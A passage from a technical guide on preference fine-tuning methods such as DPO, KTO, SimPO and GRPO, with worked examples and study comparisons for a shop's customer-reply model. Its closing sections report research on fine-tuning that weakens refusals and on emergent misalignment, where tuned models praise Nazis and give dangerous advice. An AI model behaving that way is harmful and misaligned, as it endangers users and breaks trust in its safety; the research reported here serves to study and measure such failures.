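DPO and RLHF therefore have the same ideal solution, but a real training run doesn't necessarily reach it. RLHF computes the KL penalty on responses the model generates during training. DPO computes log ratios only for the responses in its dataset, so it doesn't directly limit how the model's other responses change. Raheja and Pochhi point out that DPO guarantees the KL constraint only at the optimum, and they see this as one reason DPO overfits more easily than PPO.

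DPO worked well in its first tests, on models with up to 6 billion parameters. When judging summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summary to a human-written one in about 61% of comparisons, and the PPO model's in 57%. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen summaries alone hardly helped, which suggests that comparing them with the rejected ones mattered.

When people compared the DPO and PPO summaries directly, they preferred DPO's 58% of the time. In the same comparison, GPT-4 chose DPO's 54% of the time when instructed to judge conciseness as well, but only 47% of the time with a simpler prompt.

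### What one update does

Let *m* be the margin, the number inside σ in the DPO loss. The gradient of the loss is

∇*L* = −β · σ(−*m*) · [∇ log *p*_θ(*y*⁺|*x*) − ∇ log *p*_θ(*y*⁻|*x*)]

Each training step therefore combines an SFT update on the chosen response with a reversed SFT update on the rejected one. The factor σ(−*m*) is the probability the model currently assigns to the wrong choice. It is 0.5 at the start and falls to 0.05 when the margin reaches 3, so pairs the model already ranks correctly have little further effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this factor.

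The table works through one pair with β = 0.1.

| | Log ratio, chosen | Log ratio, rejected | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Outcome A | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| Outcome B | −5 | −10 | 0.5 | 0.474 |

In outcome A, the margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, and the loss is −ln σ(0.5) = 0.474. The chosen response is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as before, and the rejected one is about a twentieth as likely. In outcome B, the chosen response is only about 1/150 as likely as before, but the loss is the same because the rejected response's log-probability has fallen further, leaving the gap between the two log-probability changes at 5.

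These factors apply to whole responses. If the chosen response has 100 tokens, a log ratio of −5 means its tokens are about 5% less probable on average.

A higher β keeps the model closer to the reference. If 90% of people prefer the chosen response, the Bradley–Terry model implies a margin of 2.2. To reach that margin, the two log ratios have to differ by 22 if β is 0.1, but only by 4.4 if β is 0.5.

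### When the chosen response becomes less likely

In practice, the loss often falls while the average log probability of the chosen responses also falls (outcome B). *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log probability falls on test data too, for both chosen and rejected responses. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for DPO in the open-source training library TRL, says that DPO typically widens the gap between the two by making rejected responses less likely rather than by making chosen ones more likely.

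Some of this follows from the mathematics. Over many responses sampled from the reference model, the average log ratio equals −KL(*p*_ref ‖ *p*_θ), which can't be positive. If both responses in every pair come from the reference model, the log probability of the chosen responses can rise on average only if that of the rejected responses falls by at least as much.

When the chosen response becomes less likely, other responses must become more likely, which is harmless if they are just as good. To find out which responses become more likely, Razin and colleagues trained models to answer in one word whether they agreed with a statement. They first ran SFT on the preferred words, then DPO on a single prompt, and repeated this with ten prompts. The table gives the largest drop in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over the ten prompts.

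| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen word | Some words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |

In the first row, the model only switched to a lower-case "yes". In the other rows, training the model to prefer one of two similar words made words with the opposite meaning more likely.

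A toy example shows how this can happen. A token's score is the dot product of its vector and a hidden vector that represents the text so far. Suppose these vectors have only one entry, which measures how negative a word is: 2 for "Never", 1 for "No" and −1 for "Yes". To favour "No" over "Never", DPO moves the hidden entry in the direction 1 − 2 = −1. If it falls by 1, the score of "Never" falls by 2 and that of "No" by 1, but the score of "Yes" rises by 1. The score of "No" has risen relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" has risen relative to both. Real vectors have thousands of entries, but subtracting the vectors of two similar words still cancels out what they have in common, and the remaining difference can point towards an unrelated or opposite word.

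The same effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to refuse unsafe requests, using refusals as the preferred responses. Its refusal rate on a safety test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers.

One remedy is to add the SFT loss on the chosen response, multiplied by a constant λ:

*L* = *L*_DPO − λ log *p*_θ(*y*⁺|*x*)

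In the worked example, outcome B now has a loss 7λ higher than outcome A, because the log probability of the chosen response is 7 lower. Razin and colleagues found that removing pairs with very similar responses worked better. They measured similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If *h*⁺ is the sum of the model's hidden vectors over the tokens of the chosen response, and *h*⁻ is the same sum for the rejected one, the score is

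CHES = *h*⁺ · *h*⁻ − ‖*h*⁺‖²

Pairs with high scores contributed most to the displacement. Measures of token overlap between responses didn't identify these pairs reliably, so the shop can't rely on counting the words two drafts share to find them.

Training should lower the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses when the model already writes better replies than the chosen ones, as can happen with an old dataset. TRL offers a loss for this case, which lowers both probabilities but lowers the rejected response's more.

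### Wrong labels, one-sided labels and long responses

A mislabelled pair can strongly influence DPO. Suppose training has made polite replies more likely and rude ones less likely, and an employee marks a rude reply as chosen by mistake. If the margin for this pair is −2, the factor σ(−*m*) in the gradient is 0.88. For a correctly labelled pair with a margin of +2, it is 0.12, so the mislabelled pair gets about seven times as much weight.

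Correct labels can cause overfitting too. Many datasets record a single verdict for each pair, which amounts to a preference that holds 100% of the time. The Bradley–Terry probability reaches 100% only when the margin is infinite, so widening the margin always lowers the loss, whatever the value of β. The gradient shrinks as the margin grows, but repeated passes through a small dataset can still change the model a lot. IPO, a related method, avoids this by training toward a fixed margin.

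Another option is to assume that a share ε of the labels is wrong. An older release of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* describes this approach, called conservative DPO. Its loss is

*L* = −(1 − ε) log σ(*m*) − ε log σ(−*m*)

With ε = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a margin of 2.2 and rises beyond it, so training no longer favors ever-wider margins. The current manual instead offers a "robust" loss, which corrects for the average effect of flipped labels, and gives 0.1 as a typical value for the share of labels that are flipped. This loss sets no finite target for the margin, so it addresses wrong labels but not one-sided ones.

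DPO can also make responses longer. The log probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so raising every token's probability by 2% adds about 1 to the log ratio of a 50-token response and 5 to that of a 250-token one. A long chosen response can therefore reach a large margin through small changes to each token's probability. If the chosen responses are also longer than the rejected ones on average, the model can learn to write longer responses even if length isn't what made the chosen ones better. Labels from an LLM judge can add to the problem. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4, when given the simpler prompt, preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

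TRL has two settings that correct for response length. One, borrowed from the method SimPO, divides each response's log ratio by its number of tokens. The other, LD-DPO, gives less weight to the longer response's extra tokens. With drafts of 120 and 80 tokens, the first 80 tokens of each count fully and the last 40 of the longer one count less. Before using either setting, the shop should compare the average lengths of its chosen and rejected drafts. If they are about the same, it may not need a correction.

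### Using DPO with an adapter

DPO needs probabilities from both the model in training and the reference model. Full fine-tuning normally requires keeping two models in memory, but with a new LoRA adapter, one copy is enough. Running the model with the adapter on gives *p*_θ, and running it with the adapter off gives *p*_ref. A new adapter has no effect at first, so the two probabilities are equal and the DPO loss starts at 0.693.

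The reference model still adds computing time because every draft has to go through the network a second time. TRL can avoid repeating this second pass in every epoch by computing the reference model's log probabilities once, before training, and storing two numbers per pair.

The shop has to be more careful if it also used an adapter for SFT. If it continues training that adapter and switches it off to get the reference, the result is the original base model from before SFT. DPO would then measure changes from the wrong starting point, and its penalty would no longer keep the model close to what it learned from the staff's replies. The older TRL manual lists three solutions:

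- Load two complete copies of the model, each with the SFT adapter. This works but wastes memory.
- Merge the SFT adapter into the base model and train a new adapter on top. Switching off the new adapter then gives the SFT model.
- Load the SFT adapter twice on one base model, then train one copy and keep the other frozen as the reference. The second copy of the adapter takes up little memory.

Merging the adapter into the base model is awkward after QLoRA. The merged model needs 16 GB of memory if it stays in 16 bits, and Li and colleagues found that rounding it to 4 bits again can erase much of the effect of SFT. Keeping a frozen second copy of the adapter for the reference model avoids both problems.

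According to the current manual, users can pass a model with an existing adapter directly to the trainer. If they don't supply a reference model, TRL uses the model as it was before DPO started, which is what the shop wants. The list of options no longer includes the settings that named the two adapters in the older release, so old scripts may need changing.

Before the first update, the loss should be about 0.693 and both log ratios should be close to zero. If they aren't, the reference model is probably something other than the trained model's starting point.

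### TRL's default settings

In August 2026, TRL's manual listed these defaults for DPO:

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| β | 0.1 |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁶ |
| Epochs | 3 |
| Batch size per GPU | 8 |
| Maximum length | 1,024 tokens |
| Assumed share of wrong labels | 0 |

Some of these defaults don't suit the shop. For adapters, the manual recommends a learning rate of about 10⁻⁵, ten times the default, which users have to set themselves. The maximum length covers the prompt and the response together, and the program cuts off the end of anything longer. With a long customer message, that could remove the part where the two drafts differ. TRL also loads a model in 32 bits if the user gives only its name, so the shop's model would take 32 GB unless the shop asks for 16 or 4 bits.

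During training, TRL reports the average rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, which are β times their log ratios. In the worked example, these are +0.2 and −0.3 for outcome A, and −0.5 and −1.0 for outcome B. The margin between them is 0.5 in both outcomes, so although a growing margin indicates improvement according to the older manual, it doesn't show whether the chosen reward is rising or falling. The shop should therefore watch the chosen reward as well as the margin. If the chosen reward keeps falling, the shop should read some of the model's new replies to see what is replacing the chosen ones.

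## Which preference method and which preference data work best?

Researchers have published dozens of alternatives to direct preference optimization (DPO), but none has consistently beaten it in controlled comparisons. The choice of preference data often matters more than the choice of method. Still, each of the best-known alternatives was designed to fix a particular weakness of DPO, and some projects run into one of those weaknesses.

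### Four alternatives and the problems they address

The formulas use two abbreviations. The log ratio ρ(*y*) = log[*p*_θ(*y*|*x*)/*p*_ref(*y*|*x*)] compares the model being trained with the reference model, as in DPO. The average log probability per token is ℓ(*y*) = log *p*_θ(*y*|*x*)/*T*, where *T* is the number of tokens in the response.

IPO (identity preference optimization) deals with overconfident labels, which lead DPO to keep widening the margin. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, set a fixed target instead:

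*L*_IPO = (ρ(*y*⁺) − ρ(*y*⁻) − 1/(2τ))²

The constant τ plays the same role as DPO's β. If τ is 0.1, the target for the gap between the log ratios is 5, and the loss rises as the gap moves away from 5 in either direction. Suppose the reference model writes each of two drafts half the time, and everybody prefers the first. DPO's ideal model always writes the first draft, whatever β is. IPO's ideal model writes it 62% of the time if τ is 1 and 99.3% if τ is 0.1. The researchers tested IPO only on toy problems with three or four possible responses.

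KTO works with unpaired feedback, such as a thumbs up or down on a single reply. Its name refers to the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, whose theory of how people weigh gains and losses inspired it. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, gave good and bad responses separate losses:

*L*_good = λ_D · [1 − σ(β(ρ(*y*) − *z*))]

*L*_bad = λ_U · [1 − σ(β(*z* − ρ(*y*)))]

Here *z* estimates how far the model has moved from the reference model overall, so making a good response more likely lowers the loss only if its log ratio rises faster than *z*. The weights λ_D and λ_U correct for unequal numbers of good and bad examples. If the online shop has 900 replies that staff sent unchanged and 100 that they rejected, the recommended setting is λ_D = 1 and λ_U between 6 and 9.

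In one test, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with KTO on one response per prompt, which cut the training data by 72%. The KTO model won 63% of comparisons with the dataset's own responses, and a DPO model trained on all the pairs won 60%. The margins of error overlap, so KTO did about as well as DPO.

ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), which Hong and colleagues introduced in 2024, combines SFT and preference training in one stage:

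*L*_ORPO = −ℓ(*y*⁺) − λ log σ(log odds(*y*⁺) − log odds(*y*⁻))

The first term is the SFT loss averaged over tokens. In the second, odds(*y*) = *q*/(1 − *q*), where *q* = e^ℓ(*y*) is a typical token probability. ORPO needs no reference model, but Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, got better results from ORPO when they started from a model already trained with SFT, so skipping a separate SFT stage may worsen results.

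Their own method, SimPO, also drops the reference model, and it corrects for length:

*L*_SimPO = −log σ(βℓ(*y*⁺) − βℓ(*y*⁻) − γ)

The constant γ is a target margin. Without the division by length, the model wrote long, repetitive responses, and its score on a chat benchmark fell from 21.5% to 11.9%. Setting γ to zero instead lowered the score to 16.8%. SimPO took about 20% less time and 10% less memory than DPO, though the memory saving matters little with a LoRA adapter. SimPO has no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so it relies on a low learning rate and varied data to prevent that.

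These formulas may differ less than they appear to. In *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, Gaikwad (2025) analysed 33 methods and found that ten, including DPO, reduce to one algebraic form. SimPO and ORPO share another, while KTO fits neither. Methods that share a form lead the ideal model to rank responses the same way, but training can still go differently. For example, conservative DPO is in the same group as DPO, but its loss is lowest at a finite margin, while DPO's keeps falling as the margin grows.

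### Do the alternatives beat DPO?

Papers that introduce a preference method usually report that it outperforms the others. Meng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each method and tested four models on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's responses with its own. The table gives win rates in percent, adjusted for response length.

| Method | Mistral, pretrained | Mistral, instruction-tuned | Llama 3, pretrained | Llama 3, instruction-tuned |
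|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT or original model | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 20.3 | 14.4 | 35.6 |
| KTO | 13.1 | 24.5 | 14.2 | 33.1 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

DPO beat IPO, KTO and ORPO on all four models, and SimPO beat DPO. The comparison was more careful than most, but SimPO had an advantage because its settings were chosen from 12 combinations of β and γ, while DPO's were chosen from three values of β.

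Ethayarajh and colleagues ranked the methods differently, with almost the same starting model and the same preference data. On the school maths problems in GSM8K, they measured 53.5% for KTO, 40.0% for DPO and 36.5% for ORPO, whereas Meng and colleagues measured 38.5% for KTO, 21.8% for DPO and 42.2% for ORPO. ORPO went from worst to best of the three between these studies, so details of training and testing can matter as much as the loss.

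Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, tried to remove these differences by running every method in the same program. The study made about 240 training runs on instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The training prompts came from GSM8K, the preference pairs from the models' own attempts, and SFT used GSM8K's solutions.

One experiment trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with plain DPO and 19 variants, using five random seeds for each. No variant was significantly better than plain DPO, which averaged 49.8%, and only SimPO was significantly worse, at 38.2%.

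This doesn't show that the other 18 are equally good. ORPO averaged 53.9%, 4.1 points ahead of DPO, but its *p*-value of 0.013 missed the significance threshold, which was a strict 0.0026 because there were 19 comparisons. The test could therefore miss gains of around 4 points, which many projects would want.

Li's most surprising result came from comparing model sizes. The table shows GSM8K accuracy in percent. "Strict" scoring counts an answer only if it is in the required format, while "flexible" scoring also counts answers found elsewhere in the response.

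| Method | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.2 | 75.8 | not reported |
| SFT | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

SimPO went from worst at 1.5 billion parameters to best at 7 billion, and Li recommends it for models of at least that size. But its first place depends on how the scoring program reads answers. Under flexible scoring, DPO leads at 7 billion and SimPO comes fourth out of five.

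Format distorted the 3-billion-parameter results even more. Before training, that model scored 10.7% under strict scoring and 62.9% under flexible scoring. SFT raised the strict score to 18.0% but lowered the flexible score to 44.3%. DPO and SimPO also lowered the flexible score by about 20 points.

The settings are another problem. Every method used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and the preference methods in the table all used a β of 0.1. That β is normal for DPO, but Meng and colleagues recommend 2.0 to 2.5 for SimPO. With Li's values of 0.1 for β and 0.5 for γ, a pair reaches the target margin only when ℓ(*y*⁺) − ℓ(*y*⁻) is 5, which means that the chosen response's tokens are on average about 150 times as probable as the rejected one's. With a β of 2 and a γ of 1, they would need to be only 1.6 times as probable. In Li's runs, SimPO's updates were therefore almost as strong for pairs the model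 already ranked correctly as for the others.

KTO's learning rate was probably poorly chosen too, since Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a rate two to ten times that of DPO. Li trained the 7-billion-parameter models with LoRA but kept the learning rate used for full fine-tuning, although LoRA usually needs a rate about ten times as high. This may be why SFT gained only 0.6 points at that size.

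Li argues that LoRA didn't cause the reversal, because LoRA and full fine-tuning gave similar results at 3 billion parameters. However, SimPO scored exactly 6.90% with both, which is surprising for two different training methods and worth checking.

The differences between methods also disappeared on other tests. At 1.5 billion parameters, the five methods Li compared on both tests were up to 19.3 points apart on GSM8K but only 0.54 points apart on MATH, a harder set of 5,000 competition problems. That gap is smaller than the standard error of each MATH score, about 0.6 points. The models had trained only on GSM8K, so they may have learned its answer format more than mathematics.

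Li's study is good evidence that switching from DPO to another loss with untuned settings is unlikely to help much on school maths. It provides little evidence about which loss is best for writing polite replies to customers, and it doesn't justify choosing SimPO for the shop's 8-billion-parameter model.

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher et al., 2025) complements the other study by covering 17 algorithms in 3,500 runs with varied tasks, rewards and settings, but Li points out that it uses only one model size. A comparison that tunes each method at several sizes would be more useful than either study.

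### When the training data comes from another domain

Preference data often comes from a slightly different task than the one the model will do. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tested the effect of this mismatch on two pretrained models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. In one experiment, the data recorded people's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, but the models' task was to summarize news articles.

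They tried two remedies. One was to run SFT on news summaries before training on the Reddit preferences. The other was to make synthetic preference pairs for the news articles, with a larger model's summary as the chosen response and the original human-written summary as the rejected one. The table shows what percentage of the time an LLM judge preferred the Llama model's news summaries to the human-written ones. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt.

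| Method | Reddit data only | SFT on news first | Synthetic news pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 36.1 | 54.9 | 83.4 |
| DPO | 38.3 | 56.8 | 78.5 |
| KTO | 51.1 | 56.4 | 83.0 |
| ORPO | 35.3 | 57.1 | 82.4 |
| GRPO | 58.8 | 63.1 | 80.2 |

With only Reddit data, the choice of method mattered a lot. With synthetic news pairs, all methods were within 5 points of each other, and SFT on the larger model's summaries did as well as any of them. Changing the data raised DPO's win rate by 40 points.

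Some of that gain comes from the test's design. The synthetic pairs trained the models to prefer a larger model's style to human-written summaries, and the judge then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. Training on synthetic pairs also made the models' responses much less varied. The lesson for the shop is to collect preferences on its own customers' messages, even if a public dataset is far larger.

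### Whose responses should the pairs contain?

On-policy pairs contain responses from the model being trained, so they show the mistakes it makes. If the shop's model tends to promise refunds too early, some of its rejected drafts will contain such promises, and DPO will make them less likely. Lowering the probability of a mistake the model would never make achieves little.

A theoretical result described by Raheja and Pochhi also supports using fresh responses. It concerns coverage, meaning how well a dataset represents the responses a model might write. To be sure of finding the best model, methods such as DPO and IPO need data that covers all of these responses, whereas online reinforcement learning needs coverage only of those the best model would write, because it generates new responses during training. Iterative DPO is a compromise that alternates between training the model and labeling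 new pairs sampled from it.

Meng and colleagues used on-policy preference data for their instruction-tuned models. They sampled five responses to each prompt, scored them with a small reward model, and paired the best with the worst. Labeling the pairs with a stronger reward model improved the results significantly with the same training method.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) mixed both kinds of data in Tulu 3, an open recipe that Lambert and colleagues published in 2024. The recipe starts with pretrained Llama 3.1 models and applies SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. For the DPO stage, several models answered each prompt, including Tulu 3's own SFT model. GPT-4o rated the answers for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and how well they followed instructions. The best-rated answer became the chosen response and a lower-rated one the rejected response. These labels can pass the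 judge's biases on to the model.

Ai2 ran ablations that changed one part of the recipe at a time. Adding new prompts helped more than making extra pairs from the same prompts, and adding on-policy responses improved the average score. The choice among several strong judges made little difference. In early tests of the loss, a version of DPO that divides each log ratio by the response's length did better than standard DPO, SimPO and PPO, and Ai2 adopted it.

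### How different should the two responses be?

Preference pairs are more reliable training data when one response is clearly better than the other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if the rewards of two responses differ by only 0.2, people will prefer the better one 55% of the time, so a single label is little better than chance.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng et al., 2025) proposes that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even if both are worse than what it already writes. Geng and colleagues tested this on an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been through Tulu 3's SFT. They trained it on pairs in which a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen response and a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. The resulting model matched the average score of the Tulu 3 model, whose preference labels came from GPT-4o, across 11 benchmarks.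 Supervised fine-tuning on weak responses can make a strong model worse because it learns to imitate them, whereas DPO learns from the contrast between responses, which may lead the model to better answers than either one contains.

Ai2 used this idea to train Olmo 3 (2025). For the version that reasons at length, the chosen responses came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, so no judge had to label each pair. Further SFT on the chosen responses alone lowered the model's scores, while DPO on the pairs raised them. For the ordinary chat version, Ai2 also used pairs labelled by an LLM judge. Replacing Tulu 3's response models with better ones didn't help much at first, because there was too little contrast between the responses. Ai2 solved this by adding responses from weak models and using the worst response as the rejected one. It also limited the difference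 in length between the two responses, so that the model wouldn't simply learn to write more.

Olmo 3 shows that on-policy responses aren't essential. But a large gap between the preferred and rejected responses can also include irrelevant differences. If a tiny model writes the rejected responses, for example, they may contain broken sentences, which the shop's model already avoids. The shop could get a clear contrast without this problem by sampling four drafts from its own model and asking staff to mark the best and the worst.

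### How much do wrong labels matter?

People often disagree about which of two answers is better. When Karouzos and colleagues had three people compare answers to questions about engineering and cooking, two annotators agreed 69% to 77% of the time. If we assume that one answer in each pair is better and that people make mistakes independently, agreement of 73% means each person is right about 84% of the time. A majority vote of three would be right about 93% of the time, but it takes three times as much labour.

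The loss also affects how much wrong labels harm training. DPO gives a pair with margin *m* a weight of σ(−*m*), so the pairs whose labels most contradict the model's implicit rewards get the most weight. In KTO, *m* measures how well the implicit reward of a single response fits its label, and the weight is proportional to σ(*m*)σ(−*m*), which shrinks as *m* moves away from zero in either direction.

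| Margin *m* | DPO weight | KTO weight |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

KTO largely ignores examples whose labels strongly contradict the model's scores. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this protects it from mislabelled data but can also make it ignore correct examples that are hard to learn. If the shop already has thousands of noisy thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, KTO is a sensible choice. If it is collecting new labels, it can ask a second person to check the pairs where the first person's label most strongly contradicts the DPO model's ranking.

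### When is reinforcement learning the better choice?

Online reinforcement learning is most useful when a program can check the answer, as in maths or programming, because then nobody has to label pairs. In Li's experiments with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a version of GRPO reached 58.0% on GSM8K, compared with 54.4% for SFT and 49.1% for DPO. The GRPO run took 2.8 GPU-hours, about eight times as many as DPO.

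GRPO works only if the model sometimes succeeds. The model learns nothing from a problem if all its answers are right or all are wrong, because every advantage is then zero. With four attempts per problem, about 59% of problems give a mix of right and wrong answers at a success rate of 20%, but only about 4% do at a success rate of 1%. On Li's smallest model, which solved 20% of the problems before training, GRPO did slightly worse than DPO and used 6.1 GPU-hours, compared with 0.07 for DPO.

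Reinforcement learning is also easier to get wrong. Another version of GRPO in the same study lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 31.2% to 5.2%. The advantage of reinforcement learning is less clear when the reward comes from a learned model instead of a reliable check. In the news experiment, GRPO was ahead with only Reddit data but slightly behind SFT, KTO and ORPO with synthetic pairs.

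Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 use DPO first, for qualities that are easier to compare than to check, and then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Ai2 found that DPO gave Olmo 3's reasoning model a better starting point for reinforcement learning than SFT alone.

The shop should begin with DPO, because no program can reliably check whether a reply is kind. It could add reinforcement learning later if the model often gets something checkable wrong, such as the refund amount for an order. The reward would also have to cover tone, or the model could learn to state the right amount and nothing else.

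## What else changes when a model is fine-tuned?

Fine-tuning can change how a model responds to requests unrelated to the training data. The online shop trains its model only on customers' messages and good replies, but the tuned model may get worse at following instructions or become more willing to help with a crime.

The training loss covers only the tokens in the examples. If no example contains a dangerous request, the loss is the same whether or not the model would refuse one, so nothing in training preserves the refusal. The model also has no separate weights for refusing, and a LoRA adapter acts on every token, whatever the topic.

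Some of the effect of fine-tuning comes from how the model processes text that all conversations share. As a model reads a prompt, it stores vectors for each token and uses them while writing its answer. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, copied these stored vectors from fine-tuned models into their base models. The base models then took on many of the trained habits, such as always answering in German, but few of the trained skills, such as extracting data records. Much of the effect came from a few tokens in the chat template and the standing instructions before it, which were identical in every training example. Because the template's markers also appear in every later conversation, they may be how a habit learned from one kind of message spreads to others.

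### Refusals get weaker

Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning could weaken a chat model's refusals even when the training data was harmless. This still happens with newer models. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), Cao, Lyu and colleagues made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models and gave each version 288 harmful requests.

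How often a fine-tuned model complied with harmful requests depended on the kind of training data. Across seven of the models, LoRA training on general instructions and answers raised the compliance rate by at least 10 percentage points in 54 of 63 runs. Training on maths problems or medical exam questions usually changed it by only a few points, although the maths data raised it by 23 to 35 points in one model. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training on general instructions raised the rate from 0.7% to between 34% and 59% with LoRA, and to between 54% and 84% with full fine-tuning.

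Runs that differed only in their random seed ended up as much as 26 points apart. The shop therefore has to test the adapter it will use, because a good result from another run with the same data and settings doesn't guarantee that this adapter is good.

The tuned models still represented the difference between harmful and harmless requests. Cao and colleagues fitted a simple classifier (a probe) to the original model's hidden vectors and applied it unchanged to the tuned versions. At the last token of the request, it separated the two kinds of request as well as before in all 138 models. At the last token of the chat template, just before the answer starts, the typical model with weakened refusals kept 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% for the others. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) likewise argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the step that leads to a refusal. A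 probe shows what information is present, not whether the model uses it, but if this account is right, training to restore refusals should focus on refusing harmful requests more than on recognizing them.

### Emergent misalignment

A fine-tuned model can also start giving harmful advice that nobody asked for. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with only 6% of its answers to 48 questions fixed in advance.

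Training on secure code didn't have this effect. In the original tests, training on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes didn't either, which suggests that the apparent intent matters more than the code itself. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI and found that it also occurred with bad advice in eight fields, including health and car maintenance, but not with correct advice in the same fields. Rewarding bad advice in reinforcement learning (RL) also caused misalignment.

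Turner and colleagues (2025), as Wang and colleagues recount, produced emergent misalignment with just a rank-1 LoRA adapter on a single weight matrix. They also found that a model with 14 billion parameters could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of its answers stayed coherent. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-1 adapter has only 8,192 weights. It can only add a multiple of one fixed vector to the layer's output, so it can push the model towards a general disposition but can hardly store thousands of separate pieces of bad advice.

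Wang and colleagues found such a disposition inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's hidden vectors into more interpretable features. One feature was active on text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) adds that training on bad advice also weakens features of the normal assistant. Restoring one of these features brought the misalignment score below 1% in every model tested. On this account, shifting towards a character who gives bad advice lowers the loss on all the examples at once, and the model picks up the character's other habits as well.

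### How solid are the misalignment rates?

These rates come from an LLM judge. In the usual procedure, GPT-4o scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Researchers exclude refusals, code and incoherent answers, and count an answer as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers with different judges and rules for borderline scores, and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%.

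Wang and colleagues checked their judge by reading a sample of the worst-scoring answers from every model they called misaligned. This can reveal answers the judge wrongly flagged, but not misaligned answers it missed. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) compared a judge with people on 320 answers. The judge caught 85% of the misaligned answers and correctly passed 99% of the others, though the misalignment came from harmful examples in the prompt rather than from fine-tuning. A judge with the same accuracy would still flag about 1% of a harmless model's answers, so a measured rate of 1% is little evidence of misalignment.

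Fine-tuning on odd but harmless data can also lead a model to give answers that a judge rates as misaligned. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and the judge rated 5.9% of its coherent answers misaligned. Without a control like this, it is hard to tell how much of a 6% rate in a model trained on harmful data is due to the harmful content.

The effect also varies a lot between models. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, and only two became misaligned with both random seeds. Both had more than 200 billion parameters. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relationship with size across eight models and 13 datasets, most of which weren't about code. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, and calculated the shift in each as

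Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 10% to 28% gives a shift of 0.2, or a fifth of the possible deterioration. The table shows averages for five of the models.

| Model | Shift | Change in ability (points) | Change in coherent answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
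| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

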